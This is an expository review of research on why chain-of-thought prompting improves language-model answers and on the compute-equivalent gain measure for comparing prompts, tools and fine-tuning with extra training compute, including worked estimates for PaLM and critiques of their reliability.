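Writing out intermediate steps can improve a model's answer even though the steps add no outside information. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute this to how training text is organised. They give the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two connections it has seen many times.

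In terms of probability, suppose that A and C rarely occur together, that B often occurs with each of them, and that A has no influence on C except through B. Then

P(C | A) = Σ P(B | A) · P(C | B)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Take three yes-or-no variables, each of which is "yes" half of the time. If A is "yes", B is "yes" with probability 0.9, and C follows B in the same way. The right probability for C is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that has never seen A and C together, and has to estimate C directly, will tend to fall back on the overall rate of 0.5. If it first generates a value for B, and does so several times, the average of its estimates comes close to 0.82.

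Prystawski and colleagues tested this on artificial worlds, each with 100 such variables connected at random. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on a million samples from each world. Each sample included only a variable and others close to it in the network. They also chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly connected, and made sure no sample contained both members of a pair. After training, they gave the model one member of a pair and asked for the probability of the other.

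The model was clearly more accurate when it first generated intermediate variables, and it did about as well when it chose them itself as when the researchers chose the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables did not help. The advantage also disappeared when the training samples showed nearly all the variables at once. When the samples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the model did not reliably learn connections it could chain together. For pairs that occurred together in local samples, the model's direct estimates were already almost perfect, so it did not need intermediate steps.

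For comparison, they trained a model of the same design on samples that showed all the variables, including the tested pairs, and had it answer directly. It needed more than three times as much training to match the accuracy of the model that had seen only neighbourhoods and reasoned through them. In this toy world, well-organised data and a chain of thought together cut training compute by more than two thirds. But the reasoning model used more compute to answer, because each of its estimates was an average over ten generated chains.

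It is uncertain how far this carries over to real language models, because the artificial worlds contain only simple facts. Prystawski and colleagues also consider their findings more relevant to prompts that simply tell a model to reason than to prompts with worked examples, like those Wei and colleagues used.

### Chains on unfamiliar problems

If a chain of thought works by following patterns in the training data, it should fail on problems that don't fit those patterns. *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that chain of thought does work this way, and calls it "constrained imitation" of reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) test a similar idea.

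In one experiment, models learned an artificial task of transforming short strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns NCCYR into CCYRN. The models learned to write the string after each operation and then the final answer. When the test used the same combinations of operations as the training data, the entire output was correct in 100% of cases. This fell to 0.01% when the test applied the letter shift twice in a row, a combination missing from the training data, even though the models had seen both operations. In these failures, the models wrote the right reasoning but the wrong answer. Models trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other wrote the wrong steps but still got the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result.

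Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. But they quickly learned to handle unfamiliar combinations with further training in which such combinations made up only about 0.015% of the data.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, but their theorem gives that conclusion little support. It sets an upper limit on a model's error that rises with the distance between training and test data. The error itself may not rise with the limit, so the theorem allows for a collapse but doesn't imply one. Once the distance (on a scale from 0 to 1) passes one half, the limit exceeds the largest possible error and no longer constrains the model's error at all.

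Some of the experimental failures are also weaker evidence than they appear. Two of the three unfamiliar conditions tested an operation that had never appeared in training, and no learner could know what an unexplained symbol means. The result for new combinations of familiar operations is informative and striking, but it comes from models that saw only three combinations of two operations. When Feng and colleagues trained a network on expressions with 1 to 15 operators, it still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. The variety of the training data probably explains much of the difference.

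Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that the letter task involves no reasoning. He argues that applying a fixed rule is computation, whereas reasoning means choosing between approaches and turning back when one fails, which the task doesn't allow. He also thinks that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about large ones, and he points out that human experts also do badly outside their field. The revised paper partly answers the objection about size by reporting similar patterns in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the task. The objection about the task still stands.

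More recent results rule out the simplest version of the imitation view. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in mathematics, in May 2026. The model can't have copied the solution, because nobody had written one. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a critic of the usual interpretation of these chains, accepts the achievement. His working hypothesis is that models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, in which the written tokens make a useful continuation easier to retrieve. The proof is consistent with this hypothesis, since a model could arrive at a new proof by recombining familiar steps in this way. But it does show that a frontier model's chains can go much further beyond its training text than those of the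 models in the letter experiment.

### Dots and wrong steps

Wei and colleagues tested in 2022 whether the words in the chain matter or only the extra tokens. They prompted a model to write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and it did no better than when it answered directly. According to Li and colleagues' theory, this is because each dot adds parallel computation but no sequential steps, since a dot records no intermediate result that could pass from the network's last layer back to its first.

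If that explanation is right, dots should still help on problems that need more parallel work. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found such a case with a 34-million-parameter model on 3SUM, the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list sum to a target. 3SUM suits parallel work because a network can check many triples at once. The advantage of the dots grew as the lists got longer, up to 12 items, even though the models without dots had five times as many training steps. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, the large commercial models of the time, got no benefit from filler tokens on ordinary questions. The paper left open whether larger models would benefit.

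Some models now score higher when given filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested recent open-weight models without letting them reason in words. On 2-fact addition, 50 dots raised a DeepSeek model's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised a Kimi model's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about the position of a letter, DeepSeek's score rose from 61% to 70%. A Qwen model gained 4 points on the letter task but did not improve on addition. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because the network can't work on a question it has not yet received.

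These gains are much smaller than the 39 points that PaLM gained from worked examples on GSM8K, although the tasks and models are too different for an exact comparison. The extra parallel computation therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the benefit of a chain of thought.

Li and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 in which worked examples with incorrect reasoning in the prompt still improved the model's answers, and they note that the instruction to think step by step works without any examples. So much of the benefit of worked examples must come from getting the model to write its own steps, rather than from teaching it how to solve the problem. This finding fits both main explanations equally well. Errors in training data also do less harm than one might expect. Feng and colleagues removed an intermediate step and corrupted a token in 30% of their arithmetic examples,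 and a three-layer network still scored over 95%.

A model's own chain sometimes seems not to matter, which is harder to explain. Quanta Magazine describes 2025 work in which Kambhampati's group replaced correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, with no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. An irrelevant trace can't carry the intermediate results that serial computation needs, unless the model encodes them in words that appear unrelated, so the benefit on that task probably had another source. Quanta also describes a 2025 study in which 30–60% of the steps that openly available reasoning models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer. The number of tokens in a chain is therefore a poor measure of how much sequential work the model has done with them, even though every token uses inference compute.

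### Which tasks benefit, and how the benefit has shrunk

Both explanations suggest that the prompt should help most with calculation, where each result depends on earlier ones and where training texts contain many worked solutions. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) confirmed this for the models of its time by reviewing published results and running new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompts brought large gains mainly in mathematics and logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy was almost the same with and without a chain of thought unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

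Much of the gain came from carrying out symbolic steps correctly, such as the arithmetic once a problem had been put into equations. Models did this better with a chain of thought than without one, but a dedicated solver program did it better still. The same prompt can therefore raise a model's score substantially on a maths test and barely change it on a test of general knowledge, so a single efficiency factor for chain-of-thought prompting would depend more on the choice of test than on the method.

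The effect of chain-of-thought prompting also depends on the model. In *Prompting Science Report 2: The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 difficult science questions, 25 times in each condition. Telling models to think step by step modestly improved the average performance of those without special training for reasoning, but made their answers more variable. In reasoning models, the instruction barely changed accuracy, but responses took 20–80% longer.

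Many models now write out steps without being asked, and reasoning models write a chain before every answer. Among models without reasoning training, Meincke and colleagues found that the chain-of-thought prompt helped mainly those that did not already write out steps. For models that already do, a test without the prompt includes most of what the prompt used to add, so a smaller gain from the prompt does not mean that chains of thought have become less useful.

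An evaluator who compared a current reasoning model with and without the old instruction would therefore probably measure a gain close to zero, even though the model relies on chains of thought far more than PaLM did in 2022. To measure what the chain contributes, the evaluator has to prevent the model from writing one. *Reading Between the Dots* did this with Kimi K2.5 by inserting an empty block where the reasoning would normally go. This comparison may overstate the gain. Kimi's developers trained it to reason before answering, so without reasoning it may score lower than a model trained with the same compute to answer directly.

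## Compute-equivalent gain: stating a prompting gain as extra training compute

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a prompt is how much more training compute an unprompted model would need to score as well. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and estimated it for more than a dozen post-training enhancements, a term that covers prompts, tools, voting rules, fine-tuning and anything else developers apply to a model after its initial training. They wanted a common unit because ten points on a hard maths test can't be compared directly with ten points on a general-knowledge quiz.

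### The definition

The definition has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model that also took C to train, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

If C is 10²² FLOP and the unenhanced model would need 5 × 10²² FLOP to match the enhanced one, the CEG is 5. Training should be compute-optimal throughout, meaning the developer splits compute between model size and data to get the best score. When the enhancement is a prompt, steps 1 and 2 use the same trained model. Step 3 is the hard one because it usually concerns a model that nobody has trained.

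A CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful as five times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues point out that extra pre-training tends to help with many tasks, whereas a calculator only helps with arithmetic.

### Three ways to estimate C′

Davidson and colleagues took scores from the papers that introduced each technique and ran no experiments of their own. Their method for C′ depended on which scores those papers reported.

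The most cautious method gives a lower bound. If a small model with the enhancement outscores a larger model of the same family without it, C′ must be more than the larger model's training compute, so the CEG is more than the ratio of the two models' training compute. For example, on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored higher with solved examples in its prompt than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did without any. OpenAI trained both on the same number of tokens, so the ratio of compute equals the ratio of parameters, and the CEG of these few-shot prompts is above 175/6.7, or about 26.

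Where the scores provide no such pair, Davidson and colleagues sometimes fit a line. They assume that the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

score = m·ln C + constant

Suppose that k times more training compute adds S points, and that the enhancement adds E points. Then S = m·ln k and E = m·ln(C′/C). Dividing one by the other removes m and leaves

CEG = C′/C = k^(E/S)

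They apply this to a 2023 experiment by Lightman and colleagues on verifiers, which are models that rate candidate solutions to maths problems. Training a verifier on human judgements of every step, a method called process supervision, raised the score by about 8 percentage points over training it only on whether each final answer was right. Using a base model with roughly 200 times more pre-training compute had raised the score of the verifier trained on final answers from 52% to 72%, or 20 points. The CEG of process supervision is therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8.

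The slope here comes from only two models, so the data can't show whether the line is straight. The CEG also depends heavily on the slope. If the larger model had gained 16 points instead of 20, the CEG would have been 14.

In two cases Davidson and colleagues had to compare models from different families. Toolformer has fewer than 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the largest GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², which gives a CEG above 20. But the two models also differ in design and training data, so tools may not account for all of that gain. The other case is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from explanations written by larger models and roughly matched ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT's training compute was unclear, Davidson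 and colleagues took a range of 4 to 24 times Orca's and used the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 10.

### Chain of thought at three sizes of PaLM

Wei and colleagues' results on the GSM8K maths problems show how much the CEG of a single technique can vary. Google trained all three PaLM models on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The scores in the table come from Wei and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from those scores.

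| PaLM model | Training compute (FLOP) | Ordinary prompt | Chain of thought | CEG by comparison with other sizes | CEG by log-linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.9% | 4.1% | below 1 | about 0.7 |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 9.6% | 29.9% | above 8.7 | about 200 |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 17.9% | 56.9% | no larger model to compare | about 26,000 |

The prompt hurt the smallest model's performance, so its CEG is below 1. The middle model with a chain of thought beat the largest model without one by 12 points. Its CEG is therefore more than 540/62, or 8.7, which Davidson and colleagues round to 9. The largest model gained the most points from the prompt, but there was no bigger PaLM to compare it with, so its CEG can't be given a lower bound in the same way.

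Moving from 62 to 540 billion parameters added 8.3 points under the ordinary prompt. The chain of thought added 39.0 points to the largest model's score, so the log-linear formula gives a CEG of 8.7^(39.0/8.3), or about 26,000. Matching that score with the ordinary prompt would take roughly 6.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute, several hundred times the 10²⁶ that the largest runs of 2025 probably passed. Fitting the line to all three ordinary scores, instead of the last two, gives a CEG of about 350,000. Neither figure is very reliable, because the ordinary scores span only 13 points and the formula extrapolates three times that far beyond them.

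The gain grows with size because a small model can't write a usable chain of thought. Wei and colleagues report that small models often failed even to copy the pattern of the examples with new symbols, were weak at arithmetic, and sometimes never reached a final answer. They also read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter model and found that it had misunderstood the question in 20 and left out a step in 18. The largest model corrected a substantial share of both kinds of error. For example, when a 4-foot wire had to be cut into 6-inch pieces, the 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest converted the feet to inches first and got 8. On GSM8K, the prompt also lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones in Google's LaMDA family and among the GPT models.

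This pattern does not hold on every test. On a set of questions about whether a sentence about sports is plausible, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 75.2% with a chain of thought, against 72.1% for the 62-billion-parameter model without one. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 93.6% with a chain of thought, against 80.5% for the largest model without one. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore at least about 8 or 9 at both sizes.

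Davidson and colleagues estimate that the longer answers increase inference compute by up to tenfold, based on the length of the chains in Wei's prompts compared with the bare answers. The CEG does not include this increase. However, larger models also use more inference compute, and PaLM 540B needs about 8.7 times as much per token as PaLM 62B. Counting only the tokens a model writes, PaLM 62B with a chain ten times as long as the answer therefore uses about as much inference compute as PaLM 540B answering directly, and it scores 12 points higher.

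### The same prompt on other tests

Wei and colleagues tested PaLM on four more sets of maths problems, and the CEG for the 62-billion-parameter model varies widely among them. The log-linear formula gives about 10 on MAWPS, 1.7 on ASDiv and 0.9 on SVAMP, compared with 200 on GSM8K. It gives no meaningful value on AQuA, because the larger model did no better there than the smaller one under the ordinary prompt.

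In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, the highest bound on the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting comes from letter concatenation, a toy task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". The smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, solved at least 18% of these with a chain of thought, while the largest, with 540 billion, solved 7.6% without one. The CEG is therefore above 540/8, or about 67. The CEG of few-shot prompts varies as much. It is above 26 on SuperGLUE but only about 2 on two question-answering tests. The solved examples also make the prompt longer, which increased inference compute by a factor of 5 to 50 in the three cases that Davidson and colleagues checked.

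CEG also depends on how the prompt is worded. On GSM8K, LaMDA's largest model scored 6.5% with the ordinary prompt. When the prompt included reasoning for a fixed set of worked examples, the score ranged from 11.1% to 17.6%, depending on who on Wei's team wrote the reasoning and how concisely. These are gains of 4.6 to 11.1 points, so the largest is 2.4 times the smallest. Because the log-linear formula puts points in the exponent, the highest CEG would be the lowest raised to the power 2.4. If the weakest prompt were worth a factor of 5, the strongest would be worth about 49.

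### Lower figures from Anthropic's models

Davidson and colleagues were uneasy about relying on PaLM, so they made a second set of estimates for chain-of-thought prompting, using data from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Lanham's team, nearly all at Anthropic, compared models of several sizes with and without a chain of thought on eight multiple-choice tests to learn whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to the scores of the models with 52 and 175 billion parameters and calculated the CEG for the smaller one. The table shows those figures beside the accuracy that Lanham and colleagues reported for the larger one.

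| Test | CEG at 52 billion | 175 billion, no chain | 175 billion, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.05 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 1.3 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 1.2 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 2 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.4 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 1.7 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC, challenge set (school science) | 1.5 | 88% | 90% |
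| ARC, easy set (school science) | 1.4 | 96% | 96% |

Most of these figures lie between 1.2 and 1.7, far below the 9 or more from GSM8K. Davidson and colleagues dismiss the 0.05 for AQuA as meaningless. Without a chain of thought, the larger model did worse on that test than the smaller one, so the fitted line slopes downward. Yet the chain of thought helped the larger model most on AQuA, raising its score by 15 points. HellaSwag has a CEG of 2 at 52 billion parameters, the highest of the eight, but the prompt lowers the score by nearly 5 points at 175 billion. These results don't contradict each other, because they are for different model sizes, but they show that a CEG of 2 is a poor guide to the prompt's effect on the larger model.

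Davidson and colleagues give two reasons for the lower estimates. First, the tests other than AQuA involve less mathematics and symbol manipulation. Second, they expect that Anthropic trained its models on an amount of data better suited to their size than Google did with PaLM. Since both the tests and the models changed, we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. *To CoT or not to CoT?* supports the first reason well, since it found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic.

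The second reason is weaker. Lanham and colleagues did not report how much data the models were trained on. Davidson and colleagues inferred that it was better matched to model size because the Lanham paper appeared well after the Chinchilla study. But to convert model sizes into a compute ratio, they also assumed that both models were trained on the same number of tokens, as in a 2021 Anthropic paper. If so, the two models can't both have been compute-optimal, because under the Chinchilla rule the larger model should have been trained on more tokens.

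### The survey as a whole

The table lists some of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues. The one-time cost is the compute for any fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute.

| Enhancement | CEG | One-time cost | Inference cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and search (Toolformer) | above 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | above 13 on long factual questions | about 0.01% | 1 |
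| Retrieving similar text while predicting | above 43 on one text collection, less on others | below 3.3% | below 1.1 |
| Few-shot prompt | above 26 on SuperGLUE, less elsewhere | 0 | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | above 9 on many tests | 0 | 10 |
| Verifier that picks from 100 solutions | above 26 on maths | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Process supervision of the verifier | about 8 on maths | about 0.001% | 1 |
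| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations (Orca) | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1 |
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.31% | 1 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the paper of the same title, reports a typical CEG of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. The one-time compute required is less than a tenth of that used in pre-training in every case, and often less than a thousandth. A developer who already has the base model can therefore get the benefit with much less compute than a training run 5 to 30 times larger would need.

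The largest numbers in the table can overstate the gain, as the InstructGPT row shows. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to produce answers that human raters prefer, and the figure of 3,900 comes from asking human raters which answers they preferred. Davidson and colleagues call this metric overly optimistic for that reason.

### Why the estimates can be too high

PaLM 540B is a weak baseline because it was trained on too little text for its size. In another calculation, Davidson and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the best number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the training compute. By that rule, PaLM 540B should have been trained on around 3.2 trillion tokens, four times as many as it was, while PaLM 8B was trained on about twice as many as it needed. Scaling up from 8 to 540 billion parameters therefore improved performance less than the same compute could have. As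 a result, matching the gain from the prompt by scaling appears to take more compute than it would with a better-trained baseline.

The effect on a log-linear estimate can be large. Suppose that a better-trained model with the same training compute as PaLM 540B had scored 25% on GSM8K under the ordinary prompt, instead of 17.9%. The CEG for the 62-billion-parameter model would then fall from 200 to about 17. The lower bound of 8.7 would still hold, because 29.9% is more than 25%, though it would fail if the baseline scored above 29.9%. This is a good reason to prefer bounds to extrapolations.

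The choice of benchmarks also biases CEG estimates upward. Researchers who introduce a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that they are also more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it makes the technique look good. Wei and colleagues say that chain of thought helps most on difficult multi-step problems, with a large model, and where the scaling curve is fairly flat. For the same gain in points, a flatter curve gives a higher CEG. The CEG has no meaning if the baseline is completely flat or if only an agent with tools can attempt the task.

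Davidson and colleagues also introduce selection by keeping only the highest CEG for each benchmark among all qualifying pairs of models, with a few stated exceptions. This makes sense if the true CEG is the same at every model size, because the highest of several lower bounds is then the most informative. If the CEG varies with size, the reported value tends to come from the size at which the technique works best.

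### Two definitions that disagree

The gain is usually defined as how much more training compute the unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one. It could also be defined as a saving, which is how much less compute an enhanced model needs to match the unenhanced one. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this second definition is equally valid, and that the two differ when the gain depends on scale.

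The two definitions give very different results on GSM8K. PaLM 540B scored 17.9% with the ordinary prompt. With a chain of thought, PaLM 8B scored 4.1% and PaLM 62B scored 29.9%, so a log-linear interpolation suggests that a model with about 24 billion parameters would reach 17.9%. The saving is 540/24, or about 23-fold, whereas the other definition gave 26,000-fold for the same technique and model. For PaLM 62B, the saving is about 5-fold, compared with 200-fold under the other definition.

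The saving is more reliable here because it is interpolated between measured scores, although a straight line between two such different results gives only a rough estimate. It is also closer to older metrics of algorithmic progress, such as Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold reduction. A forecaster who multiplies such a reduction by a CEG from the other definition is combining distances measured on different parts of the graph.

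### Combinations of enhancements

Developers use many enhancements together, but multiplying their CEGs to forecast the combined gain would give an unstable estimate, as the results for Minerva show. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. Davidson and colleagues used the log-linear method to estimate the CEG of fine-tuning alone, and of fine-tuning with majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer.

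| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and voting | Factor added by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 | about 36 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

The last column is calculated by division. Voting appears to be worth a factor of 700 on one maths test and 1.2 on another. Davidson and colleagues say that some of these estimates "seem implausibly high" and suspect that the log-linear model doesn't fit the true scaling curve. In their main summary, they report the maths figures for fine-tuning and voting only as above 2,000.

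Two enhancements may also correct the same mistakes, so the second adds less than it would alone. Davidson and colleagues expect such diminishing returns when several enhancements serve the same task, but found too few studies that reported results for enhancements both separately and together. Gundlach's experiments with small Transformers found the same kind of overlap among improvements to training.

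In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to quantify the overlap by making rough guesses at each technique's CEG on an "average task" and at how well it combines with earlier techniques. They did this for SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, because a leaked or openly released model can become more dangerous as others add enhancements to it. For chain of thought, they chose a CEG of about 3, between the results from PaLM and those from Anthropic's models. To account for overlap, they multiplied the square root of this figure by the CEG of 26 for few-shot prompts, which gives 45 for prompting as a whole.

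To combine all the techniques, they put them into five groups, sorted the group totals from largest to smallest, and discounted each one more heavily than the last:

total CEG = C₀ · C₁^M · C₂^(M²) · C₃^(M³) · C₄^(M⁴)

Here C₀ is the largest group total and M is a number between 0 and 1. At M = 1 the groups multiply fully, and at M = 0 only the largest counts. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6. Their group totals for late 2023 are 169 for data and fine-tuning, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds (the programs around a model) and 16 for tools. With these values, the formula gives about 45,000. They consider values of M from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, which give totals from about 1,200 to 2.4 million. Multiplying the five group totals together would give about 860 million.

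There is little evidence for choosing M. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts, Lifland and colleagues estimated a CEG of 4 for one agent program, 400 for another and about 1,800 for both together. The combined figure is slightly more than the product of the other two, so the gains did not overlap. But these estimates come from a line through the scores of only two models. Lifland and colleagues also think it would be practically impossible to enhance GPT-2 until it matched GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap the total CEG for that task below 10,000. Their central estimate of the total for the average task is higher than this cap, so that estimate can't apply to every task and every base model.

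### The case for using the estimates in aggregate

Davidson and colleagues accept most of these criticisms. They don't have high confidence in any individual estimate, but they believe the estimates together are informative about the typical benefit of an enhancement. They conclude that cheap techniques can bring improvements that would otherwise take one or two orders of magnitude more pre-training.

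Averaging reduces errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, such as noise in a benchmark score, but not errors that mostly point the same way. Undertrained baselines, favourable benchmarks and the rule of keeping the highest pair all tend to raise the estimates. Using lower bounds pushes them down, but nobody knows by how much. Davidson and colleagues made two sets of estimates only for chain of thought, and the second set was several times lower. The evidence supports the weaker claim that many enhancements are equivalent to several times more training compute on the tasks they suit. A typical figure of 10 to 100 needs better evidence, and it should not be applied to tasks that the original papers did not test.

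### Experiments that would measure it directly

According to Davidson and colleagues, researchers running a proper test would need to train a family of models compute-optimally at several sizes, choose the benchmarks in advance, and run every model with and without the enhancement. They could then read C′ from a measured curve and see how the CEG changes with scale. Gundlach's comparison of LSTMs and Transformers follows much of this design, but it tests network architecture rather than prompts.

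Lifland and colleagues proposed experiments that need no new pre-training. They would keep a few base models fixed and run each benchmark with many combinations of enhancements, using code that is mostly available online. This would directly measure how much a second or third technique adds to the first. They could also hold inference compute constant. They did not do so when estimating their historical trend, a roughly tenfold rise in total CEG per year, so part of the apparent progress may come from using more compute for each answer.

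Such experiments would also reduce the need to convert gains into training compute. Lifland and colleagues still find the CEG somewhat useful when changes are small, since the conversion then requires only a short step along the scaling curve. For longer-term forecasts, they tentatively recommend tracking raw benchmark performance on the specific capability of concern, because a rising CEG can mean either that enhancements are improving or that additional training has stopped helping.

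## Gains that extra training compute does not match

Calculating a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) requires an unenhanced model that scores as well as the enhanced one. For some enhancements, nobody has trained such a model, and for others, training one would be impossible. People often call these gains qualitative, but they use the word for at least four different observations, each of which affects the CEG differently.

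| Observation | Effect on the CEG |
|---|---|
| The score jumps from near zero | Finite, but hard to estimate until the unenhanced model's own score has risen |
| More training compute does not raise the unenhanced model's score | Grows without limit as the enhanced score approaches the plateau, and has no value above it |
| The bare model cannot attempt the task | Undefined, because there is no baseline score |
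| The score rises faster with training compute | Finite, but different at every scale |

### A baseline that levels off

Suppose an unenhanced model scores 10% on some test after 10²¹ FLOP of training, and every tenfold increase in compute halves the distance to a ceiling of 30%. It scores 20% at 10²² FLOP and 25% at 10²³, but never reaches 30%. An enhancement doubles the score at every level of compute, so the enhanced model's ceiling is 60%.

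| Training compute (FLOP) | Unenhanced | Enhanced | Compute needed to match without the enhancement | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 10% | 20% | 10²² | 10 |
| 2.1 × 10²¹ | 14% | 28% | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 2.6 × 10²¹ | 15% | 30% | no finite amount | infinite |
| 10²² | 20% | 40% | no amount at all | undefined |

Between 10²¹ and 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, the enhancement's benefit rises only from 10 points to 14, but the CEG rises from 10 to 1,000. Near the plateau, the CEG mostly reflects how flat the baseline is, as Davidson and colleagues warn.

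In this example, the compute saving at a fixed score stays finite. It is 10-fold for an unenhanced model trained on 10²² FLOP and about 4,400-fold for one trained on 10²⁵ FLOP. But it only covers scores below 30%, so it leaves out the enhanced model's gains from 30% to 60%.

The TruthfulQA benchmark, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, shows how a baseline that doesn't improve with scale can inflate a published figure. Davidson and colleagues give a CEG above 220 on it for WebGPT, the version of GPT-3 that can use a browser, when it also picks the best of several answers. These additions helped a 760-million-parameter model more than scaling it up to 175 billion parameters did. But TruthfulQA was built from questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that even the largest GPT-3 did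 no better than chance on it. The figure of 220 is the ratio of training compute between the two model sizes, so a much smaller benefit from browsing would have given the same bound.

Researchers can also mistake a flat stretch in performance for a permanent plateau. The Word in Context benchmark asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training. GPT-3's developers thought its architecture or training objective might be the reason, and suggested training a different kind of model at a similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without a major redesign. Before PaLM, the CEG of a technique that solved this test would have looked infinite, even though about five times more compute was enough to raise the baseline above chance.

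Claiming that training compute will never match a gain therefore requires a reason to expect the plateau to last. The circuit theorems give such a reason for long serial problems if the number of layers is fixed, but developers can add layers as they scale up.

### A steeper curve

Suppose a model scores 10% at 10²¹ FLOP with or without some technique, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points without the technique and 20 points with it. The technique's CEG is then 10 at 10²² FLOP, 100 at 10²³ and 1,000 at 10²⁴. Below 10²¹ FLOP, the technique lowers the score.

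Chain-of-thought prompting more or less steepened PaLM's scaling curve, but that is a weak reason to call the gain qualitative. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers also steepened the scaling curve, and researchers routinely count that change as an efficiency gain.

### Jumps from near zero

Jason Wei, the first author of the chain-of-thought paper, also led the work on emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, with the sharp improvement at 10²³ FLOP.

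"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also applies the term "emergent" to techniques that don't help until a model is large enough. By this standard, chain-of-thought prompting emerged in LaMDA at about 10²³ training FLOP. Fine-tuning models to write intermediate results helped with eight-digit addition from only 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. These thresholds can change. In one experiment, fine-tuning on instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design.

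Extra training compute can still match a gain that appears as a sudden jump in score. If the unenhanced model's score jumps at 10²³ FLOP and a prompt makes the same jump happen at 10²² FLOP, the CEG at 10²² FLOP is 10, however large the jump.

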